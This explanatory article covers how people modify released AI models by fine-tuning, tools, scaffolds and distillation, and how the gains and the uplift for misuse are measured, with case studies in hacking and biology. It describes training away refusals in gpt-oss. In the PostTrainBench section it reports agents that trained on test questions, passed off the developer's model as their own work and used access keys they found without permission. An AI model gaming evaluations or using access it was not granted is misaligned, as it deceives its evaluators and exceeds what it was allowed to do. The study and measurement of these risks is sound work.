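# Raising an AI model's capabilities after release: methods, misuse and responsibility

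## What is a downstream modification, and how is its effect measured?

A downstream modification is any change to a foundation model, or to the software around it, by someone other than the organisation that originally trained the model. A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many different tasks, such as the models inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few organisations can afford to build a leading one, but a great many people modify existing ones. They train the model further on medical texts or computer code, connect it to a search engine, write software that takes it through a long job step by step, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt.

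Most downstream modification is ordinary commercial and scientific work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, pointed out that the original developers lack the capacity and the specialist knowledge to adapt their models to every trade. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, reportedly held more than 900,000 of them by early 2025, and many seem to be altered versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. The same techniques can also make a model better at harmful work after the developer has finished its safety tests.

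### Training, weights and access

A foundation model is a neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of connected units that do simple arithmetic. Each connection has a strength, set by a number called a weight, or parameter, and large models have billions of these. The weights start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. Training software then gives the network a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights contain whatever the network has learned about grammar, history, chemistry or programming, and there is no separate store of facts. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the software to run them therefore has the model.

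According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or scores its attempts and reinforces the better ones (reinforcement learning). Finally, the developer combines the model with an interface, content filters, web access and other software to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

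Fine-tuning shifts a model's weights in the same way, but starts from trained weights instead of random ones. The model already has what it learned in pre-training, so fine-tuning has to add only what is missing. OpenAI's researchers needed only about 6,200 human demonstrations to teach GPT-3, a model from 2020, to answer questions using a web browser. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that this fine-tuning took about 0.01% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

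Fine-tuning can also be done on a much larger scale, where it saves little compared with training from scratch. To make Codex, an early programming model, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of computer code. GPT-3's original training had used 300 billion tokens of text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3 gave no better final result than starting from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from, though it did reach that result faster.

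What a modifier can do also depends on how the developer provides access to the model. Users of a hosted product such as a chatbot can only type prompts and read the replies. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own program send requests to the developer's computers and receive the answers, so the customer can build software around the model. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through the API. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer's machines use them to adjust a copy of the weights, which the developer keeps. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on private hardware and alter them at will.

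These arrangements give the original developer very different amounts of control. A developer that runs the model as a service can log requests, block some of them, suspend an account or correct a flaw for every customer at once. It can do none of this once the weights are public. Websites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses, nobody can recall the copies people have already made. Even without the weights, anyone with ordinary API access can write better instructions, build a program around the model or collect many answers and pick one.

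### Who does what

Medical note-taking is a common and harmless use of open-weight models that illustrates the different roles people play. Suppose Meta publishes the weights of a Llama model. A small software company fine-tunes the model on sample consultations to turn a doctor's dictation into a tidy clinical note. A hospital buys the fine-tuned model and installs it on its own computers. A doctor there dictates, then reads and corrects the note.

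Meta is the original developer because it trained the foundation model. The software company is the modifier, which policy papers usually call a "downstream developer". Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as any actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model that another actor developed. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the modified model in its work, and the doctor is the user. The patient has none of these roles but bears the consequences of a wrong note.

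One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the hospital's own programmers had written a tool that lets the model look up drug interactions, the hospital would be both modifier and deployer. If it installed the finished product unchanged, it would be only a deployer. Laws such as the EU's AI Act have their own definitions of these roles.

### Raising capabilities, removing safeguards and bringing out hidden abilities

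Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, and they often add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Williams and colleagues write that a modifier can increase risk by removing or evading these safeguards, or by improving the model's capabilities. Removing safeguards changes which requests the model answers, but making the answers better requires raising its capabilities. For example, a model that gives useless advice on a dangerous subject will still do so after someone has trained away its refusals.

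In practice, the loss of refusals and the gain in capability get mixed up. Research reviewed by Williams and colleagues has shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Test scores can also combine the two effects. If the original model refuses half the questions in a test and the tester marks each refusal as a failure, a modified model that never refuses will score higher even if it has learned nothing. To find out whether capability has risen, a researcher has to compare the modified model with a version that has lost its refusals and is otherwise unchanged.

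Some modifications give a model knowledge or skill that it lacked, while others bring out an ability that the weights already contained but that the model did not show by default. Researchers call the second kind elicitation. The usual example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to reason step by step before answering, or shows it a few examples of such reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics problems, this raised the score of a Google model with 62 billion parameters more than making the model nine times larger would have. Prompting does not change the weights, so the model must already have had the ability.

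Codex looks like the opposite case, in which fine-tuning added an ability. Chen and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that they wrote by hand to keep the solutions out of the training data. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters and no special training in code solved none of them, while a Codex model of the same size solved 28.8% at the first attempt. A score of zero does not prove that the ability was absent, since a poor prompt can also produce a zero, and many cases of fine-tuning probably both add abilities and elicit existing ones. The difference matters for responsibility because an elicited ability was already in the model at release, and a sufficiently thorough test could in principle have found it.

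### Five families of modification

Davidson and colleagues surveyed the methods known in late 2023 and sorted them into five categories, which later policy papers also use.

Tool enhancements connect a model to outside software, such as a search engine or a calculator, whose output the model can read. Prompting enhancements change only the input text, for instance by putting a few solved examples before the question. Scaffolding is a program around the model that manages its steps, its memory and the flow of information between copies of it. AutoGPT, an early scaffold that was very popular with programmers in April 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out in a loop. Solution-choice methods generate many candidate answers with the model and select one by majority vote or by using a second model to rate them. Data enhancements produce more or better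 material for fine-tuning. For example, a modifier can clean up scientific papers without losing the equations, or train a small model on detailed explanations written by a larger one.

The families overlap a good deal. Most AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) combine prompting, scaffolding and tools. A modifier can also introduce a tool by describing it in the instructions or by fine-tuning the model to use it.

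### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing these methods is awkward because researchers test them on different things. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a general knowledge quiz may stand for very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into one unit, the computation that goes into training. Take a model that needed C operations of training, and note its score on some test. Apply the modification and note the new, higher score. Then work out C′, the training computation that an unmodified model of the same kind would need in order to reach the new score. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

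$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the modification helped as much, on that test, as a fivefold increase in training would have.

Measuring C′ directly would mean training a series of models of different sizes. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they searched published results for cases in which a small modified model beat a larger unmodified one. If the larger model took 20 times the computation and still scored lower, C′ must be more than 20 times C. Many of their figures are therefore lower bounds, such as "more than 20" or "more than 9".

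In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, an open-weight model with about 6 billion parameters, to decide when to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator. They showed GPT-J a few examples and had it insert possible tool calls into a large collection of web text. They ran every call and kept those where seeing the call and its result lowered the model's error in predicting the words that followed by at least a fixed amount, compared with seeing no call or a call without a result. Then they fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls. When the fine-tuned model writes a call, the surrounding program pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes the model.

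The fine-tuning added around 0.1% to the compute used to train GPT-J. It ran for 2,000 steps, each with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, this comes to about 10¹⁹ operations, compared with about 1.5×10²² for the original training.

For comparison, Schick and colleagues used the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1×10²³ operations to train, slightly more than 20 times GPT-J's 1.5×10²². On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-J scored 7.5%, GPT-3 scored 14.0% and Toolformer, the modified GPT-J, scored 40.4%. On one test of factual recall, they scored 17.8%, 26.8% and 33.8% respectively. Since Toolformer beat a model trained with more than 20 times as much compute, the compute-equivalent gain on these tests is more than 20.

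The same modification helped much less on other tests. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, Toolformer scored 48.8%, well below GPT-3's 65.9%. But it beat OPT, which was trained with about seven times as much computation, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on question answering at more than 7. On questions in foreign languages there was no consistent gain, although the model could use a translation tool. In German it did worse than the unmodified GPT-J because the extra training had reduced its ability in some languages. The gain from this modification therefore ranged from none to more than 20, depending on the test.

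Schick and colleagues also ran Toolformer with its tools switched off. It still scored 14.8% on ASDiv, about double plain GPT-J's score. They suspected that training on so many worked sums had improved the model's own arithmetic. So roughly a fifth of the improvement on that test came from the training, and the rest came from having a calculator.

The other families produced gains of roughly similar size. The figures below come from the survey by Davidson and colleagues. SuperGLUE is a test of language understanding, and LATS is an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions.

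| Family | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web browser for answering questions | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, lower on other tests | None | 5 to 50 |
| Scaffolding | LATS | More than 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 |
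| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 attempts | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data for fine-tuning | A larger model's explanations as training material | About 10 across a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the survey, summarized it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The summary put the typical gain at between 5 and 30 and the one-time cost at under 10% of pre-training in every case, often under 0.1%. The last column of the table matters as much as the one before it, because some methods with no training cost make each answer many times more expensive. That increase is trivial for a person with one question but serious for a company with a million customers.

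### How far to trust these figures

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method and said they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Some comparisons, including Toolformer's, are between models from different families, which differ in more than the amount of training. Researchers who publish a new technique also tend to report the tests on which it does best. Because most modifications help in only one domain, a gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make a model as useful overall as one with 20 times the training.

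A high ratio can also mean that extra training does not improve performance on the test. In an extreme example, Toolformer scored 27.3% on a set of date questions ("What day of the week was it 30 days ago?"), while GPT-J scored 3.9% and the far larger GPT-3 scored 0.8%. The calculation again gives a gain of more than 20, but a model needs a calendar to find today's date, which it cannot learn from any amount of past text. The ratio is meaningless for tasks that an unmodified model cannot attempt, such as running laboratory equipment, which is why Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds.

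An estimate can depend heavily on which models are used. For chain-of-thought prompting, Davidson and colleagues first found a gain of about 9 on several tests, using Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra computation look less effective than it is. When they repeated the estimate with other models on eight different tests, seven of the results were between 1.2 and 2. The eighth was meaningless because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. Fitting a simple curve to the results of one mathematics model gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues called estimates of this sort implausible. Multiplying the gains from separate methods also doesn't give the gain from using them together. They expected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

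Later work has addressed some of these problems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured compute-equivalent gains by direct experiment. However, it used a small model of about 165 million parameters and studied improvements to model design and training, which normally only a developer can make. A follow-up study of the enhancements themselves, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, concluded that the existing data were insufficient. It recommended testing modified models directly on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities instead of relying on compute-equivalent gains and an imaginary average task.

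The figures also all date from 2023 or earlier, and the value of a given amount of computation has changed a great deal since. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the training computation needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year. If the newer estimate is even roughly right, a twentyfold gain in 2023 was equivalent to about a year of general progress.

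Part of that progress comes from original developers applying the survey's methods themselves. They now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so a modifier who asks a model to think step by step adds little. The survey is good evidence that cheap changes to the models of 2020 to 2023 produced large improvements in particular domains, and it led Davidson and colleagues to recommend a safety margin for future improvements. It cannot show how much a model released this year could still be improved.

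### Counting attempts: pass@k

Many tests of modified models report a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. A model that succeeds once in four tries has a pass@1 of 0.25, but someone who can run it ten times and keep whatever works will succeed far more often. The success rate for a single attempt can therefore badly understate what a patient user can get from a model.

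The obvious way to measure pass@k is to run the model k times on each task and see whether anything worked. The result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues recommended running the model a larger number of times, n, counting the successes, c, and then calculating how often a random selection of k runs would contain at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

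The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The top is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. Suppose a model attempts a task 12 times and succeeds 3 times. There are 220 ways to choose three of the twelve runs, and 84 ways to choose three from the nine failures. The chance of drawing only failures is 84/220, or about 0.38, so pass@3 is about 0.62. For a test with many tasks, researchers calculate pass@k for each task and average the results.

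Chen and colleagues showed that estimating pass@3 directly from the observed success rate gives results that are too low on average. With 3 successes in 12 runs, that method gives 1 − (1 − 0.25)³, or 0.58. The proper formula also lets researchers calculate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 from one batch of runs, and it is still standard five years later. The 2026 textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* teaches it using an example with 50 successes in 200 runs, where pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is a little under 0.95.

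A high pass@k helps only someone who can recognise the successful attempt. A version of Codex with further training on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts, and a set of automatic checks to show which attempt worked, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the checks, the figure dropped to 44.5%. Most of the benefit of trying a hundred times therefore depended on having a reliable check. For misuse, the right value of k depends on the task. Someone who can retry freely and sees at once whether an attempt has worked gets something close to pass@100. Where failure has serious consequences, or is hard to tell from success, pass@1 is a closer estimate.

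### Uplift

These scores measure what a model can do, but whether a modification makes misuse worse depends on what people can do with it that they could not do before. This is measured by uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a given AI system than with whatever they would otherwise have used. If the task has only two outcomes, success or failure, uplift is the success rate with the system minus the success rate with the best available alternative.

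Toolformer shows that a large improvement in a model can add little to what its users can do. The model's score on arithmetic problems rose more than fivefold, and the compute-equivalent gain was over 20. But a person who can set up a sum and owns a pocket calculator gets almost nothing from it, and calculators were already cheap and widely available.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous subjects. Imagine, with invented numbers, that novices complete 20% of a test exercise with an open-weight model, 30% with a modified version of it, and 30% with a search engine and an ordinary commercial chatbot. The modification raised the model's usefulness by ten percentage points but gave a would-be wrongdoer no uplift, because the search engine and chatbot work just as well. If novices had completed only 10% with those tools, the uplift would have been twenty points, half of it from the modification.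 Comparing the modified model with the unmodified one isolates what the modifier contributed, and comparing it with the other available tools shows whether that contribution matters. The answer will also differ from person to person, since an expert's alternative includes the expert's own knowledge.

Without such a comparison, it is hard to show that a modification caused harm. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". They thought this might be partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. News reports on AI misuse seldom mention which model the system used or whether anyone had modified it.

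Policymakers apply the same test to releases of whole models when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* objects that if every release is compared only with the one before, each step may look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Ten modifications that each add two points of uplift over the last would together add twenty, though none would have looked alarming. One remedy is to also measure against a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the resources of a particular year.

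## How much can further training in one domain add?

Fine-tuning in a single domain has raised some models' test scores fivefold and left others' almost unchanged. The gain depends largely on how well the original developer had already trained the model in that domain and on the quality of the new training material. Someone modifying a model can train it to imitate worked examples, reward it for answers that a program can check, or train it on a stronger model's outputs.

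### Imitating worked examples

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, uses the same procedure as pre-training, but the text consists of tasks paired with good answers. The software measures the model's error on each token with a penalty called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln(\text{probability of the correct next token})$$

A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7. The software usually skips the task's tokens when calculating the loss, since the model needs to learn to write answers rather than questions.

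About a thousand examples can be enough if the task is narrow enough. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 3.8 to 12.2 billion parameters, to place honeypots, which are decoys that a defender puts in a computer network to catch intruders. The best places for them change whenever a machine leaves the network. The training set had 1,047 cases for which a mathematical solver had computed the right answer. The researchers scored each model by how much worse its placements did against the best possible attack than the ideal placements would have, so a lower score is better.

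The fine-tuned Mistral model, with 7.2 billion parameters, scored 217. Four commercial models without fine-tuning scored between 511 and 541, and five of the six fine-tuned models beat all four. The commercial models were budget versions, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose sizes are not public. The effect of size is clearer among the open-weight models, where the smallest, after fine-tuning, beat the untuned version of the largest, which has three times as many parameters.

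However, the untuned models were a weak baseline, since choosing among the possible placements at random scored 480, better than any of them. Sayed and colleagues also split their cases at random instead of by network, so the same network could appear in both training and testing with a different machine removed. Their experiment is good evidence that a small model can learn one narrow task, but weak evidence that it could handle unfamiliar networks.

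### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, not worked solutions. The model tries each task several times, and a program scores each attempt, for instance by running the model's code or comparing its final number with the correct one. In one common version, the training software compares each score with the average for that task. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

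If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The method therefore works best on tasks the model can already solve occasionally. It also depends on how well attempts can be checked. A program can immediately check whether code passes its tests, but it can't determine whether a laboratory procedure would work in practice.

Imitation and reinforcement learning can also be combined. Researchers at Princeton, for example, improved a model's results on hacking exercises by training it on its own successful attempts.

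### Learning from a stronger model

Good worked examples are expensive when experts write them, so modifiers often have a stronger model write them instead. Training a weaker model (the student) to imitate the stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation. The training procedure is the same as for imitating examples from any other source.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it for capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises where players prove they have succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text. The teacher, an open-weight model called DeepSeek-V3, wrote 9,464 step-by-step records of challenges being solved. After training on them, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, solved 33.4% of 323 test challenges at the first attempt, up from 22.0% before training and roughly level with its teacher.

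Smaller student models gained about as much. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from 20.1% to 29.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter version from 13.3% to 23.2%, slightly above the untuned model four times its size. But most of the successes were on exercises for high-school students. The largest student model still solved only 13.5% of the 192 university-level challenges. It solved seven of the 40 professional ones, up from two, but these numbers are too small to measure the improvement precisely.

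### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. During training, the software must store a correction and usually some running averages for each weight, which takes several times as much memory as the model itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

The weights in a neural network are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096).

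$$W' = W + BA$$

Together, B and A have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W. Their product is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the add-on can change every weight, but not all of them independently, because every change has to be a combination of 16 patterns. The number of patterns is called the rank. A low rank is often enough because the model already has most of the skills it needs, and adapting it to one kind of work takes a fairly simple change.

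When training ends, the modifier can add BA to W permanently or keep it as a separate file. Sayed and colleagues used a rank of 8, and their add-ons had less than 0.3% as many parameters as the models they modified. The files ranged from 14 to 97 megabytes. The add-on for a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters took up 78 megabytes, while the model needs about 15 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Such files are easy to share, and people who modify image models exchange many of them.

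### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. Such an attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They trained the larger of the two versions of gpt-oss with the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

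The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

For biology, the model learned to search the web while it reasoned. Its training tasks included public and in-house biology questions, exercises in spotting mistakes planted in laboratory protocols, and general web research. Scores on many biology tests rose substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model browsing the web and no longer refusing. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model beat the approximate expert score of 20%, though much of that gain came from no longer refusing. On debugging protocols, where the released model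 rarely refused, the fine-tuned model remained below the experts despite being trained for that skill.

Wallace and colleagues also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. A model reaches that threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the in-house tests and lost on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. Fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that the testers had given a browser. None of the rival open-weight models received the same fine-tuning, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them.

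The hacking results were much weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command-line terminal and a browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Its score on these rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. They also tested models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out a long series of steps. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed one without hints.

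Removing refusals and giving the model a browser had helped most in biology, but neither made a difference in the hacking exercises. The original gpt-oss never refused them, and the fine-tuned model did not try to use its browser in 74% of cases. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses: wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, and a few hundred extra exercises did little to improve it.

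Imitating successful solutions from an early version of o3, or having the model choose among several possible next steps, also helped little, adding at most four percentage points. Retrying was more promising. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

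The study may still underestimate what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and did not cover finding unknown flaws in real software. They also used basic scaffolds and did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Some margins of error were several points wide. They concluded that the release would add only slightly to the risk from existing open-weight models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

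### The Feyospace models

A year later, a much smaller team of seven people reported far larger gains in hacking. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models on 164,269 records of completed tasks, about five-sixths of them in computer security and the rest in ordinary programming. The team trained the models only to imitate these records, without reinforcement learning.

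Li and colleagues' main test was CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, the model has to find a known flaw in a program and write an input that triggers it. They reported an average improvement of 23.76%, but the separate results show that this figure is in percentage points.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
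| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75% | 51.29% | 41.54 | 426% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07% | 50.07% | 21.00 | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51% | 63.24% | 8.73 | 16% |

The three models gained an average of 23.76 points, and their average relative gain was about 171%. Much of both averages comes from the model with the lowest starting score. Without it, the average gain would be about 15 points. On capture-the-flag challenges, the three models improved by 6.70 to 13.00 points.

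The improvement on CyberGym does not seem to come from more guessing. Li and colleagues examined 200 tasks for the model that gained most. Before fine-tuning, it submitted more than one answer on 49 of them. Afterwards it did so on 7, and it usually worked out a well-aimed input before submitting anything.

Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than triggering it, and here the gains were limited. None of the three models reached either of the top two levels of ExploitBench, which tests this skill. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a fourth Qwen model specifically to build working attacks. Its coverage of the abilities in the test rose from about 13% to 19%, but it did not reach either of the top two levels.

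The best Feyospace model ranked tenth on the public CyberGym leaderboard on September 1, 2026, and all three ranked first among models of similar size. But Li and colleagues also tested several unmodified open-weight models, and three scored higher than the best Feyospace model: DeepSeek-V4 Flash (70.74%), GLM-5.3 (80.6%) and Kimi K3 (82.9%). An attacker who can run one of those three gets no uplift on this test from the Feyospace training. The fine-tuned models matter more to someone with limited hardware, since a 27-billion-parameter model needs far less hardware than the largest open-weight models.

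### Why the results differ

Both projects trained models for hacking, but they started from different models and used different tests, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference affected their results. Prior training probably explains a large part. Gpt-oss had already been through broad reinforcement learning of the kind that teaches a model to work through long tasks. Among the Feyospace models, the strongest at the start gained the least. The fine-tuning eliminated 46% of the weakest model's failures on CyberGym but only 19% of the strongest model's, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the smaller gain.

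The training material also differed, as OpenAI had 264 challenges to practise on and the Feyospace team had 164,269 records. Many of the Feyospace training tasks resembled CyberGym's, which may be why the gains were larger on CyberGym than on capture-the-flag challenges.

A large amount of loosely related training material is no substitute for material from the domain itself. Li and colleagues compared two models that other groups had made by training the same Qwen model further, mainly for programming. The original model solved 19.68% of a set of university-level hacking challenges. One of the modified models solved 23.40%, and the other solved only 4.79%.

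The most capable teacher model is not always the best one. Li and colleagues found that student models learned well from teachers that spell out their reasoning in detail. The most capable teachers wrote more concisely, and students with fewer than about 300 billion parameters did not reliably learn from them. In individual cases, these students copied the short style but could not fill in the steps it left out.

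A reliable check on success provides the reward in reinforcement learning, and in imitation training it lets a modifier discard examples that do not work. The Feyospace team kept only records where running the program had confirmed the result. Biology offers fewer such checks. For example, OpenAI's long-answer biology test relied on another model to grade answers against a list of expected points.

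Even a falling loss is a poor guide to success. Sayed and colleagues kept training past the point where the loss on unseen cases was lowest, normally a sign to stop, and the models placed their decoys better. The ranking of the six models by final loss was almost the reverse of their ranking on the task, though six are too few to establish a pattern. A modifier who can test the real outcome therefore has a considerable advantage over one who can only compare text.

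### What it costs

Fine-tuning can cost anywhere from tens of dollars to the millions in OpenAI's hypothetical attack. Thinking Machines, a start-up, runs Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models on the company's own computers. Tinker opened to all customers in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it could train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Tinker uses LoRA, which, according to The Decoder, lets several customers' training jobs share the same hardware. This should lower the price.

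Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, put the cost of training Qwen3-8B at $0.40 per million tokens, rising to $0.44 on July 17, 2026. Zhuo and colleagues trained the same model twice through 9,464 examples of at most 32,768 tokens each, or no more than 620 million tokens in total. That would cost about $270 at the higher price, plus the cost of writing and checking the examples. Huynh, writing for a company that rents out computing power, estimated that renting the chips directly would cost between a quarter and half as much for small models.

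In a May 2026 update to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform and had closed it to new users. According to CostBench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026*, existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Training GPT-4o costs them about $25 per million tokens, and reinforcement learning on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, costs $100 an hour. OpenAI's withdrawal makes fine-tuning more dependent on open-weight models.

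### AI agents that fine-tune other models

Fine-tuning still takes some expertise, but AI agents can increasingly supply it. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small model that had only been pre-trained, a test to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on one advanced chip. The agent had to find its own data, choose a training method and write the code. The researchers repeated this with four models and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, tool use, health advice and creative writing.

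The unmodified models scored 7.5% on average, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers trained for general use scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' improvement may have come from getting the models to follow the test's format, because the unmodified models scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Agents did best on narrow tasks with clear answers. On a test of writing correct calls to outside software, one agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own trained version scored 67%. Google trained its version for general use, while the agent needed to improve only one skill. Renting the chip for a single run cost up to about $30. Running the agent cost extra, from under $35 to about $910 for all 28 combinations of model and test, depending on the agent.

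Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting the developer's finished model as their own work, or using access keys they found, without permission, to generate training data. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to check for broken rules and gave any run it flagged only the unmodified model's score.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the score achieved by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The same paper introduced a team of agents that draws on a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time, so that it can tell which changes help. Using the model GLM-5.2, this system scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in an ordinary coding scaffold. The developers'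 versions still scored much higher, at 51.1%, and their lead was particularly large in creative writing, where success is hard to check.

Improving several skills at once is harder for agents than improving one. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents selected training data from Hugging Face to improve a model in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance together. The agents saw the results of one set of tests after each of five rounds, and the final scores came from a separate set. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, raised the final scores by only 2.3 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and a third agent made the models slightly worse. In seven of nine cases, the scores that the agent could see peaked before the final round.

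### Forgetting and loss of variety

The average gains in that experiment were small, but scores in individual subjects changed a lot, in both directions. After Claude Opus 5 trained a small Mistral model, the model's score in medicine rose from 23.7% to 38.5%, and its score in programming rose by nearly 13 points. Its mathematics score fell from 38.9% to 34.6%, although mathematics was one of the subjects the agent was supposed to improve. With another starting model and a weaker agent, the mathematics score fell by 8.7 points.

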